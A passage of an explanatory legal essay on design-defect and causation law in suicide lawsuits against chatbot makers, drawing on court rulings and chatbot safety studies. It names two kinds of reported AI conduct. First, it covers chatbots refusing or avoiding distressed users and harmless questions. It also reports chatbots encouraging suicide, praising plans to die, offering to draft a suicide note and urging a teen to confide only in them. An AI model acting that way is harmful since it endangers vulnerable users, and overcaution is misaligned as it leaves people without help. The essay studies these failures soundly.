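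Consent removes part of the difficulty. OpenAI has since introduced a Trusted Contact feature, which lets a user name an adult in advance. If the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify that person, and trained staff review the situation before any short message is sent. But the people in most danger may be the least likely to name anyone. Sophie Rottenberg, 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Nobody else was in a position to raise the alarm, but she might have told ChatGPT nothing if she had expected it to pass her words on.

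## Deciding whether the design was defective

A family can win a strict-liability claim for defective design without proving what the company knew, but only if the chatbot counts as a product, because strict liability does not cover services. Calling a chatbot a product brings in a well-developed body of law that some people would describe as "highly punitive", according to George Mason University's slide presentation *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

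### Product, service or expression

Strict liability developed around physical goods. The summary of American law that Florida's courts follow on this subject gives examples of products, including a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the term. A later version defines products as tangible goods sold for use or consumption. It also covers other things, such as electricity, that people distribute and use in much the same way. Software might qualify on that basis, but Ayanian notes that courts have typically viewed it as a service.

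A chatbot could also be neither, because its users receive words. Courts, including the one in the mushroom-guide case, generally refuse to treat ideas and words as products. In *Garcia*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida cited a similar ruling about a video game that a mother blamed for inspiring a player to stab her son. The court in that earlier case held that the game was not a product for this purpose, because the alleged harm came from the ideas the game expressed.

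But the *Garcia* court also cited a Florida case against the ride-hailing company Lyft. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. The trial judge treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from an idea in it. The *Garcia* court likewise held that Character.AI was a product so far as Megan Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not so far as they arose from the ideas or expressions within it.

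Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the court also let Garcia sue Google as the maker of a component. She had alleged that Google contributed technology to the app and took a substantial part in integrating it.

California courts have not settled whether an app is a product. Two trial judges considered the question for Uber's app about a month apart. Judge Kerry Bensinger, in a *Tentative Ruling* (2023), agreed with Uber that its app was not a product. Judge Marcella McLaughlin, in *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), let a strict liability claim proceed because the plaintiffs had alleged that the app was a product, which was enough at that stage. She noted that a trial court's written ruling has no value as precedent, so neither decision binds the judge in the ChatGPT cases.

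Rulings on social media are also mixed. In 2023 a California state judge found Facebook more like a service than a product, but did not consider whether its recommendation algorithms might be products. The same year, a federal judge in California compared some alleged defects in social media platforms to defects in physical goods. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a legal guide, treats *Garcia* as extending the federal judge's reasoning to chatbots.

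National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI's filings in the coordinated cases call ChatGPT a "software based service", and says this description will be "dispositive" if a court accepts it. That is true of the strict liability claims but not of the whole litigation, because the families also plead negligence, which applies to services whether or not they count as products. In March 2026, for example, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports.

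No judge appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT is one.

### When the design writes the words

The *Garcia* court's distinction between an app and the ideas it expresses works well for Lyft, because its app isn't designed to persuade users. The distinction is much harder to apply to a chatbot, because the chatbot's design produces the words.

The family of the fifteen-year-old whom the chatbot told to confide only in it could complain about the advice, which is an idea. They could also complain about the company's design choices: it trained its model to foster attachment, gave it a memory for his secrets and never checked his age. Both complaints are about the same reply. Even a complaint about content can become a complaint about design. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, Adam Raine's parents argue that the lack of effective content safeguards was itself a design defect.

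The *Garcia* court reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Taken literally, this reasoning would make every complaint about a chatbot's words a complaint about its design, since no reply is possible without the design, and the exception for ideas would cover nothing. To set a boundary, a judge could ask whether the company can fix the problem without choosing which opinions its chatbot may express. Age checks, limits on memory and an easy way to end a conversation pass this test. Sycophancy probably passes too, since a developer can train a model to agree less whatever the subject. A demand that the chatbot never describe death as freedom looks more like a demand about ideas, which may be a problem for Mathias Habib's family.

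The National Law Review notes that traditional defect analysis involves identifying which part of a design went wrong, which is hard when developers can't fully explain a single reply. A plaintiff can instead show how the model tends to behave. If a chatbot writes the same kind of reply in 40 of 100 similar conversations, that tendency is a property of the product, just as pulling to the left is a property of a badly built car.

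### What an ordinary user expects

In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court set out two ways to prove a design defect. Under one, the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or foreseeable way. According to Ayanian, the Raines rely on this test.

The test favours plaintiffs because jurors are ordinary consumers. They don't need an engineer to tell them that a homework chatbot shouldn't offer to help a boy write a suicide note. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court limited the test to cases in which people know from everyday experience what minimum safety requires. OpenAI can argue that nobody has everyday expectations about how a language model behaves after thousands of messages. That argument is reasonable for a slow drift in tone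 but weak for a reply that praises a plan to die, because people can see what is wrong with such a reply without technical knowledge.

Expectations also change with the news. By late 2026 many people have read that chatbots sometimes encourage suicide, and a company could argue that users no longer expect better. Accepting that argument would have the perverse result of making a product less defective as its victims became better known. A company's own promises, however, can raise expectations. Character.AI's rating of twelve and up, for example, gave parents reason to expect the app to be suitable for a child.

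### Weighing the risk against the benefit

The second way is the risk-benefit test, under which a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost with it. In California, once the plaintiff proves that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. In many other states, the plaintiff must prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

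The comparison concerns the disputed feature, not the whole product. OpenAI can't defend a missing safeguard by showing that ChatGPT helps millions of people with their work, unless the safeguard would have prevented that help.

An example shows how the factors fit together. All its numbers are invented.

- **Users:** a company's chatbot has 10 million.
- **Probability of harm:** each year, dangerous replies contribute to the deaths of 2 users in every million, or 20 people.
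- **Severity:** the example counts each death as a loss of $10 million.
- **Safeguard:** when a user discloses suicidal intent, software passes the conversation to a more careful model that follows instructions written by clinicians. This costs $8 million a year and halves the probability of harm.
- **Side effects:** the safeguard spoils 200,000 harmless conversations a year, for instance by treating a novelist as a patient, at a loss of $5 each.

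The safeguard lowers the yearly probability of death by one in a million, so its benefit is 10,000,000 × 0.000001 × $10 million, or $100 million. It costs $8 million, plus $1 million for the spoiled conversations. The net gain is $91 million, so a design without the safeguard easily fails the test.

The company would do better to dispute the probability of a death than the cost of the safeguard, which is worth having if it prevents even one death a year. The safeguard would not prevent every death that dangerous replies contribute to. If there were only one such death a year, it would save $5 million on average, less than the $9 million it costs, and the existing design would pass. Nobody knows how many deaths any real chatbot contributes to. In California that uncertainty hurts the company, because it has the burden of proof once the family has shown causation.

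This arithmetic also makes it easier for small companies to justify leaving out a safeguard. With 100,000 users, the same safeguard would prevent one death in ten years, a benefit of $1 million a year. A version costing $2 million would not be worth it, even though each user would be in the same danger. Juries don't have to do this calculation, and a jury might well reject its result.

### Warnings that someone would have read

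A product can pass both tests and still need a warning. A family claiming failure to warn must show that a proper warning would have changed what happened. The defendants in *Garcia* said that Megan Garcia had not alleged that she monitored her son's technology, used parental restrictions or routinely read software warnings. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida accepted that a plaintiff who doesn't read a warning label loses such a claim, as does one who already knew the risk. But it knew of no authority requiring Garcia to allege a history of heeding warnings. At that stage, it was enough for her to allege that she would have kept Sewell off the app had she known its dangers. At a trial, the defendants could have questioned her about her habits.

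Companies will point to the warnings they already give. OpenAI's terms of service, for example, tell users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of medical guidance, according to *the warning label*, a newsletter post by scenarica. Few people read terms of service, and that warning is about a different danger. A more useful warning would say that the chatbot's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and would reach a parent when a child opens an account or starts using it for hours a day.

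A warning to parents would also avoid the weakness in the Shamblins' theory, which is that a user who depends on a chatbot may ignore an on-screen notice. But courts are wary of letting a company rely on a warning when it could reasonably have removed the danger by changing the design.

### Whether a safer design was available

The best evidence that a chatbot could have been safer is a competing product that was safer. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared six products under the same conditions. Most of the team work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. They had a language model play six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, first with suicidal thoughts and then, in separate conversations, with an explicit plan. Each conversation ran for 20 turns on the public version of the product.

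The researchers collected 960 conversations between May and July 2026, 120 for each of eight set-ups, three of which were different Characters on Character.AI. Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as validating harmful beliefs or displacing human relationships. The researchers counted the conversations with at least five instances.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
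|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The products also responded differently to greater danger. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 23.3 percent when the simulated user had only suicidal thoughts to 10.0 percent when the user had a plan, while Grok's rose from 65 to 100 percent. Even the two safest models produced at least one harmful instance in nearly half of their conversations, so a plaintiff suing OpenAI or Anthropic could also use the study.

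If someone died in mid-2026 after talking to one of the worse-performing chatbots, the family could argue that a safer design was feasible because competitors already offered one. A companion app might reply that its users want romance and role-play, and that a chatbot as careful as Claude would spoil both. The company would then have to explain why it couldn't offer role-play to other users without giving dangerous replies to people planning suicide.

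Character Technologies might also blame the users who write many of its Characters, but the results don't support that defence well. The therapist, friend and bully Characters scored within eight percentage points of each other. This suggests that most of the trouble came from what they had in common, though three Characters are a small sample.

A defence lawyer could challenge the study's methods. An OpenAI model judged the replies, including those of another OpenAI model. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours but did not check the labels the judging model assigned. Only four of the six agreed with the original definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most in companion apps once the user had a plan. Liao and colleagues later revised their definitions. They say their data can't show whether the failures came from training, from the instructions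 given to the model or from some other part of the product. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a safer result was achievable, but a jury could not use it to identify what the company should have changed.

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding a protocol that they had written with clinicians. It told the model how to acknowledge what the person had disclosed, check whether the person was safe and help the person reach support, with different instructions for different levels of concern. The researchers gave eight models about 3,200 social media posts, sometimes with the protocol and sometimes without it. Most of the posts came from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts or from a collection of posts about self-harm. A separate model checked each reply for 29 possible faults, without knowing whether the protocol had been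 used.

The protocol significantly reduced the share of faulty replies in 22 of 24 comparisons (eight models on three sets of posts). Without any help, the models made at least one fault in between 17.8 and 63.9 percent of their replies to the Reddit posts. With both the protocol and labels describing the post, they did so in 1.9 to 3.3 percent. The protocol is a strong candidate for a reasonable alternative design because it reduced faults and consists only of written instructions, which a developer can use without retraining the model.

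The date of the evidence matters as much as its strength. GPT-5.5's good behaviour in 2026 is weak evidence of what OpenAI could have built when it released GPT-4o two years earlier, just as a modern car's brakes don't prove that an old car was defective. The protocol study is more useful because two of its models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, came out in the summer of 2024. Both improved greatly with the instructions, which didn't depend on later technology.

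Still, Goel and colleagues tested replies to single posts, mostly with small models, and GPT-4o-mini is a smaller version of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The study can't show that written instructions would have kept working after months of messages, and the Raines would need an expert to test that on GPT-4o.

### Simulated users and real ones

Researchers simulate suicidal users because testing chatbots on real ones would be unethical. The simulations take work to get right. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) reports that its early simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. The team, most of whom work for the mental health company Spring Health, rewrote the instructions so that the simulated users wrote less and left when they got nothing useful.

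The test uses 100 invented people, 30 each at high, medium and low risk of suicide and 10 at no risk. Each has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the chatbot. A judging model then answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, about whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the person to human care, was supportive and kept within the proper limits of an AI. The team ran it on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4.

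There is some reason to accept one machine's grading of another here, though a jury might distrust it. In an earlier study by the same group, clinicians who rated the same conversations reached an agreement score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The judging model agreed with the clinicians at least as well. This shows that the model can stand in for a clinician who reads a transcript, but not that the transcript resembles a real conversation.

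The cost of the test may matter more in court than any score. Belli and colleagues estimate that testing one company's model costs about $220. A company that released a chatbot in late 2026 without running this test or something like it would struggle to argue that testing was too expensive. This reasoning does not apply to 2024, when the test did not exist, although a developer could have paid clinicians to write one.

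A good result wouldn't clear a company either. The test begins each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, whereas the families suing OpenAI complain about a chatbot that remembered what users had confided for months. The test also covers only the text of the replies, so pop-up helplines and human reviewers don't count in a company's favor. And because the profiles of the 100 invented people are public, a developer could train its model to do well with them and not with others.

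Simulations cannot show what a real person did after reading a reply. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) came closer by examining 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The conversations date from September and December 2025, and all the users had agreed to share their data for research.

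Ash has two safeguards. The model is supposed to offer crisis resources, and a separate safety classifier scans the user's messages and displays a banner. To find failures, the researchers had a language model search the conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and it flagged 800. The classifier had already caught 456, so psychologists reviewed the rest and confirmed that the risk was real in 80. In 77 of those, the model had offered crisis resources anyway. The other three concerned self-harm without suicidal intent.

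Stamatis and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 0.38 percent, or 3 in 800. A plaintiff's lawyer would instead count only the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed. The model also failed in 3 of those, or 3.75 percent. Both figures are correct, but neither is the failure rate for everyone at risk.

To estimate failures across all conversations, the researchers had clinicians read a random sample of 600. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. From this they calculate that failures probably occur in no more than 0.5 percent of conversations. That figure is low mainly because 99 percent of the sample involved no risk. Six conversations are very few for judging how Ash responds to people at risk. If it failed 39 percent of them, it would still offer resources in all six conversations about one time in twenty.

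The study counts a conversation as a success if the user received crisis resources, whatever else the chatbot wrote. Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT added crisis resources to dangerous information, and the study would count such a conversation as a success.

Even so, the audit is useful to plaintiffs. It shows that by late 2025 a company could run two independent safeguards on a commercial chatbot, and that the second caught most of what the first had missed. A company could also check real conversations for failures with a few psychologists. A jury would have to decide how much of this a company with hundreds of millions of users could reasonably do.

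### When a refusal is the failure

A chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all would never praise a plan to die, but it would also turn away people who have told nobody else. In the protocol study, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, refused or avoided between 20.9 and 28.4 percent of the posts when it had no special instructions. Those posts mostly described the writers' distress and did not ask for anything dangerous. Goel and colleagues argue that a model may need to refuse a request for harmful instructions but can still respond to the person.

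Making a model less likely to refuse doesn't make it safe. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 what kinds of suicidal thinking a Reddit post contained, but not how to respond, its refusals fell from 12.9 to 1.2 percent, but its share of faulty replies rose from 55.5 to 71.8 percent. A safety classifier that only alerts the model to a user in danger may therefore do harm unless the model can also respond appropriately. Liao and colleagues found something similar in longer conversations, where Grok recognised the danger in 85 percent of its conversations but still had one of the highest rates of harmful behaviour.

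A cautious design can make a chatbot less likely to answer low-risk questions directly, as Ash shows. Stamatis and colleagues compared Ash's model, without its classifier, with several general-purpose models, also without their products' extra safeguards. On prompts about suicide and self-harm, 0.4 percent of Ash's replies were harmful, compared with 12 percent for GPT-5 and 29 percent for GPT-5.2. But on factual questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, such as how many Americans die by suicide each year, Ash answered directly only about 5 percent of the time, while the GPT-5 models always did. Ash might ask why the user wanted to know, which could be kind to someone in trouble but irritating to a student writing an essay. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether this is well-judged caution or indiscriminate avoidance.

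Clinicians regard excessive caution as a fault, though usually a lesser one. Under the rubric that Belli and colleagues use, a chatbot loses marks for seeing danger in plainly harmless messages, asking rigid or unnecessary safety questions, or sounding robotic. The rubric classes these faults as "suboptimal" with a low potential for harm, and reserves its worst rating for failures such as missing the risk or not providing crisis resources.

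The risk-benefit test can account for this. Suppose the invented company with 10 million users chooses a blanket refusal instead of the careful model. The refusal costs only $1 million a year and prevents 12 of the 20 deaths. But it turns away people the chatbot would have helped, and 7 of them die. It also spoils 2 million harmless conversations, at a loss of $10 million. The net gain is $39 million: a net five deaths prevented, valued at $10 million each, minus $11 million in costs. That is better than no safeguard but much worse than the $91 million gain from the careful model. If the refusals led to 11 deaths instead of 7, the blanket refusal would be worse than no safeguard. The number of people harmed by refusals is the hardest of these figures to find, because people the chatbot turns away leave almost no record in its logs.

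A conversation counted as a failure can still help the user. In one of the three that the Ash study counted as failures, the chatbot gave no crisis resources but calmed a user who wanted to self-harm. The user later wrote that the urge had gone away.

In the Raines' case, OpenAI can defend its alleged decision to drop outright refusal by citing the research on refusals. The instruction to keep the conversation going is harder to defend, because the same research suggests that a model that continues the conversation must also be able to respond appropriately.

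## Deciding whether the reply caused the harm

A family that proves a chatbot's design was defective, or its maker careless, must also show that the death would not have happened otherwise, which lawyers call cause in fact. The family must then show proximate cause, a connection close enough for the law to assign responsibility. Proximate cause has usually been the bigger obstacle in suicide cases. Courts traditionally treated the person's own act as a superseding cause, meaning a later act that ends an earlier actor's responsibility.

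A family can prove cause in fact and still lose on proximate cause. In *Lucas v. City of Long Beach*, a 1976 California case, a 17-year-old had died by suicide in police custody. The jury found that a sergeant had carelessly failed to inspect the cell or summon medical care, and that either step would probably have prevented the death. But it also found that the suicide was not reasonably foreseeable. The appeals court treated the suicide as a superseding cause, according to Legal Newsline.

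### California's substantial-factor test

California judges tell juries that conduct causes harm if it is a "substantial factor", meaning one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it needn't be the only cause, so a jury can find that depression, trouble at school and a chatbot all caused one death. Conduct normally fails the test if the same harm would have happened without it.

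The jury must consider what would have happened without the wrong the family alleges. If the family alleges a defective design, the jury compares what happened with what would have happened if the same person had used a safer version of the chatbot, rather than no chatbot at all. If the family alleges that the company should have warned parents, the jury must consider what the parents would have done if warned.

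The fifteen-year-old whom the chatbot told to confide only in it might have drafted a message to his mother and deleted it a minute after reading the reply. A record of this on his phone would be strong evidence that a better reply would have changed what he did. If he had instead written weeks earlier that he would never tell her, the reply might have made no difference.

Adam Raine's parents make the first kind of allegation. They say he wanted to leave something in his room so someone would stop him, and that ChatGPT asked him not to. If they prove that he followed this advice, a jury can consider what his parents would have done if they had found it. Mathias Habib's family has a harder task, because there may be no single moment in months of philosophical conversation when a different reply would have saved him.

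Both families will probably call experts. In a tentative 2024 ruling in a suit that blamed a doctor for a patient's death, Judge Loren Freestone wrote that an expert has to explain why the facts make it more probable than not that negligence caused a death, rather than simply assert it.

### When suicide ends responsibility

The traditional rule that suicide breaks the chain of causation comes partly from a time when English law treated suicide as a felony. The California Court of Appeal reconsidered the rule in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). Justin Tate's widow and children said the defendants had threatened and accused him in front of friends, relatives and business associates until he took his own life. The defendants replied that suicide always breaks the chain. The court disagreed, noting that suicide had never been a crime in California.

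The court held that a defendant who intends to cause serious distress is liable if that distress is a substantial factor in the suicide, even if the person who died acted deliberately and no one could have foreseen the death. A defendant who was merely negligent is normally not liable unless the negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. A person may know what he is doing and still be unable to resist such an impulse, so the court asked whether he could have decided against suicide despite his illness.

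The rule on intended distress probably won't help many families suing chatbot makers, because the court said the rule doesn't cover a defendant who acts intentionally but doesn't mean to injure anyone.

The exception for uncontrollable impulses fits better where ChatGPT allegedly drove someone into psychosis than where the user planned his death over months. But the California Court of Appeal later read the exception broadly in *Grant v. F. P. Lathrop Constr. Co* (1978), reasoning that a condition producing such an impulse is itself a form of insanity, a term that covers many kinds of mental disorder.

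*Tate* also recognised older cases in which even a voluntary suicide did not excuse a defendant who owed the person a special duty. Hospitals had to protect patients who might harm themselves. Under some states' laws, a saloonkeeper who sold a man too much drink could be liable for his suicide even if drunkenness was only one of its causes.

The court left open whether a voluntary suicide still ends the defendant's responsibility if it was a reasonably foreseeable result of the defendant's wrong. This is the question that matters most for chatbots, and the California Court of Appeal came close to settling it in *Green v. Healthcare Services* (2021). Jeffrey Green, 33, entered a residential addiction treatment centre and wrote a note there saying he would be suicidal if he left. A psychologist assessed him, concluded that he was not suicidal and placed him under observation. He died by suicide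 soon afterwards.

The rehabilitation centre argued that the jury should have been told about superseding cause. The law firm Horvitz & Levy's *Rehabilitation center that could reasonably foresee its patient’s suicide may not assert* (2026) explains that the court disagreed, because a suicide can be a superseding cause only if it was not reasonably foreseeable. The jury had necessarily found that the suicide was reasonably foreseeable when it found the centre negligent.

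If a judge applies this reasoning to ChatGPT, OpenAI's superseding-cause defence will add little to its denial of negligence. OpenAI can reply that the centre had taken Green into its care, which makes his case similar to the hospital cases. But the reasoning depends on foreseeability, which courts can apply to a company that has no one in its custody.

### The suits against Amazon

Washington State's highest court has since applied similar reasoning to a seller that never met its customers. Four people aged 17 to 27 each bought a product on Amazon's website and used it to die by suicide, and their families sued the company. The families alleged that Amazon had known of such deaths since 2018, removed reviews by grieving relatives and kept selling the product without checking buyers' ages.

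The trial court let the claims go ahead, but a state appeals court ruled for Amazon in 2024. A federal judge had done the same in a parallel case the year before. The law firm Dechert (2024) describes the reasoning in both cases. The federal judge held that the buyers had chosen the product because they knew it was dangerous, so a missing warning could not have caused their deaths. The state appeals court relied on a 1930 ruling about Harvey Arsnow, who had died by suicide after a taxi severely injured him. His widow lost because she couldn't show that he had acted while delirious or on an uncontrollable impulse.

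In *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc.*, the Washington Supreme Court revived the four families' claims on 19 February 2026. The court said the taxi case did not control this one, though it did not overrule it. It drew on an earlier decision about a hospital that already knew a patient was suicidal. Driving is careless because of the risk of injuring people, not the risk of suicide, whereas the families alleged that Amazon knew buyers were using the product for suicide. The court held that suicide did not bar their claims as a matter of law and that a jury should decide whether the suicides were foreseeable. Amazon can still argue misuse and the buyers' own fault.

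The justices agreed on the result but not on how much to change the old rule. Justice Mungia would have abolished it, arguing that a person in unbearable pain acts under duress and so does not legally act voluntarily. Another justice also wanted to drop the rule, but objected to an equally sweeping replacement and would have let juries decide case by case. Deciding case by case seems better for chatbots, since one user may be delusional when he dies and another may have calmly considered suicide for a year.

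On 12 March 2026 the Ninth Circuit followed *Scott* and reversed the federal judge in *McCarthy v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), a suit by the families of two other young people. The appeals court said it was a question of fact whether an adequate warning would have dissuaded one of the young people. The decision is not binding precedent, and the court expressed no view on whether the claims would succeed. The case now goes to discovery, according to EPIC, a digital rights group that welcomed the ruling.

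A family can also lose on foreseeability once a court looks at the evidence. The Tennessee Supreme Court considered a suit against a man who had allegedly failed to take precautions while a potentially suicidal person was in his home. The court found too little evidence that he could have foreseen the suicide, so it held that the suicide was a superseding cause.

The Amazon rulings help the families suing OpenAI with proximate cause, at least as persuasive authority, but help less with cause in fact. Amazon supplied a physical product that the buyers used, whereas a chatbot's maker may have supplied only words, and the family has to show how those words affected the person's thinking. On the other hand, Amazon knew only that some of its buyers were suicidal, while many of the people who died after using ChatGPT had allegedly told it they were.

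### OpenAI's account of Adam Raine's death

In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and offers several other explanations. His parents argue that the death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices," as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

OpenAI first points to Adam's history. Metz reports in *In court, OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame for teen’s death* that, according to the company, Adam told ChatGPT he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. That history makes it more plausible that he would have died without ChatGPT. But it doesn't rule out ChatGPT as a contributing cause, and injury law generally doesn't excuse a defendant because the victim was already vulnerable. Adam had also lived with those thoughts for years, so his parents can ask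 what changed and point to the rise from occasional chats to hundreds a day. OpenAI can answer that a worsening illness might explain both the heavier use and the death.

In its filing, OpenAI also blames the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress", according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, responds that ChatGPT counselled Adam against telling his parents about his suicidal thoughts. If it did, OpenAI can hardly treat the parents' failure to act as an unrelated cause. The word "obvious" is also awkward for OpenAI, because Adam allegedly told ChatGPT far more than he told his family.

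On causation, OpenAI can argue that Adam ignored more than 100 referrals, by its count, and would have ignored another. That would weaken a claim that ChatGPT made too few referrals, but it wouldn't rebut a claim that its other replies made him worse. Edelson says OpenAI has no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life, when ChatGPT allegedly gave him a "pep talk" and offered to write a suicide note.

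Finally, OpenAI says that Adam broke its terms of use. The terms barred anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's or guardian's consent, and barred all users from using it for suicide or self-harm and from bypassing its safety measures. Users also had to accept that they used ChatGPT at their "sole risk". Edelson objects that the company is blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act." He says that OpenAI twice changed the model's rules so that it would discuss self-harm.

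### Misuse, shared fault and a child's age

A claim doesn't fail just because the user broke the company's rules. In California, misuse is a complete defence to strict product liability only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A rule against using ChatGPT for suicide suggests that OpenAI foresaw such use. OpenAI would do better to argue that Adam deliberately bypassed reasonable precautions. The parents could answer that a safeguard a distressed teenager can bypass may itself be defective.

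The user's own fault more often reduces the award than ends the case. According to Mungia, even slight fault could once defeat a plaintiff's entire claim in Washington. Washington and California now reduce the damages by the injured person's share of fault. In *Green*, the jury put 65 percent of the fault on the treatment centre and 35 percent on Green. Legal Newsline reports that this cut his mother's award from $3.9 million to $2.5 million. Since 2023, however, a Florida plaintiff who bears more than half the fault generally recovers nothing for negligence.

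The division also gives OpenAI a reason to blame others even if it can't escape liability. Suppose a California jury values a family's financial loss at $1 million and its loss of companionship at $3 million. It assigns 50 percent of the fault to the chatbot's maker, 20 percent to the person who died and 30 percent to a school that ignored warnings. The company can be made to cover the school's share of the financial loss as well as its own, so it may owe 80 percent, or $800,000. For loss of companionship it owes only its own 50 percent, or $1.5 million. Blaming the school saves it the school's 30 percent of that loss, or $900,000. If the jury blames a parent, that parent's own damages normally fall as well.

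Some families could avoid a reduction in damages for the user's fault. The judges in *Tate* thought it would be anomalous to blame a person for an involuntary act caused by the defendant's negligence. They also noted that the victim's carelessness is generally no defence to an intentional wrong. A family that relies on foreseeability instead, as Green's mother did, can expect the jury to consider the user's share of the fault.

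A user's age greatly affects his share of the fault. California juries compare a child with a reasonably careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience. A sixteen-year-old can therefore be partly at fault, but a jury shouldn't expect an adult's judgment from him. Mungia quotes earlier Washington cases that describe young people's "immaturity, impetuosity, and failure to appreciate risks and consequences." He was discussing warnings, but the same qualities also affect how much a jury should blame a teenager for ignoring one.

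Adam's age also weakens the terms of use as a contract. California lets minors cancel most contracts, and if a minor dies, the heirs or personal representative can do so. OpenAI could still cite the terms as evidence that it had warned Adam. But citing a ban on unsupervised minors raises the question of what the company did to enforce it, especially if ChatGPT had recorded his age.

### What research can say about cause

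Psychiatric research can help a jury judge whether a family's account is plausible, but most studies so far don't measure whether chatbots make suicide more or less likely.

News reports and court complaints describe single cases, such as that of a Belgian man who died in 2023 after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. They can show in detail what happened and in what order, but not what would have happened without the chatbot, and they leave out most of the people whom a chatbot helped. Sophie Rottenberg, for example, told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that she hid from her therapist, but that alone can't show whether she would have told the therapist without the chatbot.

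Studies of chatbots' replies cover more conversations but usually include little information about the people in them. In research led by Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, three chatbots regularly refused to answer the six highest-risk questions about suicide, but their responses to other questions varied, according to Fortune (2025). The researchers didn't rate the quality of the replies. Even the audit of Ash, which examined the chatbot's replies in real conversations, didn't track whether any user later attempted suicide.

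In a survey published in 2024 by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, 3 percent of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. This is some evidence that a chatbot can help, since people are well placed to describe their own thoughts. But the survey had no comparison group, and it couldn't include anyone who had died.

Randomised trials allow a fair comparison by assigning people to groups by chance. In their month-long study, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. But participants chose how long to talk, so the link between heavy use and worse outcomes is only a correlation. The researchers measured loneliness and dependence but not suicide.

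A 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College, found that symptoms of depression fell more among its users than among people on a waiting list. This is good evidence that a carefully designed and supervised chatbot can reduce distress, but it doesn't show how ChatGPT affects a suicidal teenager.

A trial that measured deaths would be unethical and enormous. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If a chatbot raised that rate by half, a year-long trial would need roughly 560,000 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Suicidal thoughts are much more common, so researchers can study them with far fewer people, but most people who have such thoughts never attempt suicide.

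Even a perfect randomized trial wouldn't settle whether a chatbot caused a particular death. If a chatbot raised the risk of suicide by half, there would be three deaths for every two that would have happened anyway. Based on statistics alone, the chance that the chatbot caused any one of them would be one in three, too low to meet a standard of more likely than not. That chance would reach 50 percent only if the chatbot doubled the risk.

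An average can also hide harm. If a chatbot prevented 100 suicides and caused 100 others, a clinical trial would show no overall effect. A jury therefore needs evidence about the individual, such as the timing of the replies, what the person did after reading them, medical records and testimony from people who knew the person. Chatbot cases have unusually good evidence of this kind because the transcripts record what the person wrote minute by minute. But people leave things out, and they sometimes write things that aren't true.

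### How juries treated social media

Two verdicts in March 2026 show what jurors may do with such evidence. In Los Angeles, a young woman said that Instagram and YouTube were designed to be addictive and had damaged her mental health from childhood. Meta, which owns Instagram, blamed her difficult family life. California's test allows for several causes, so the jury could have accepted that her family had harmed her and still found for her. It found that both companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her harm and awarded her $3 million in compensation, with 70 percent of the responsibility assigned to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube.

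The verdict suggests that a chatbot company won't automatically escape liability because a user had other causes of distress. But the plaintiff could tell the jury firsthand how the apps had affected her, which families suing over a death can't do. She also didn't have to prove that the apps had caused a death, so the jury never had to decide whether a suicide was a superseding cause.

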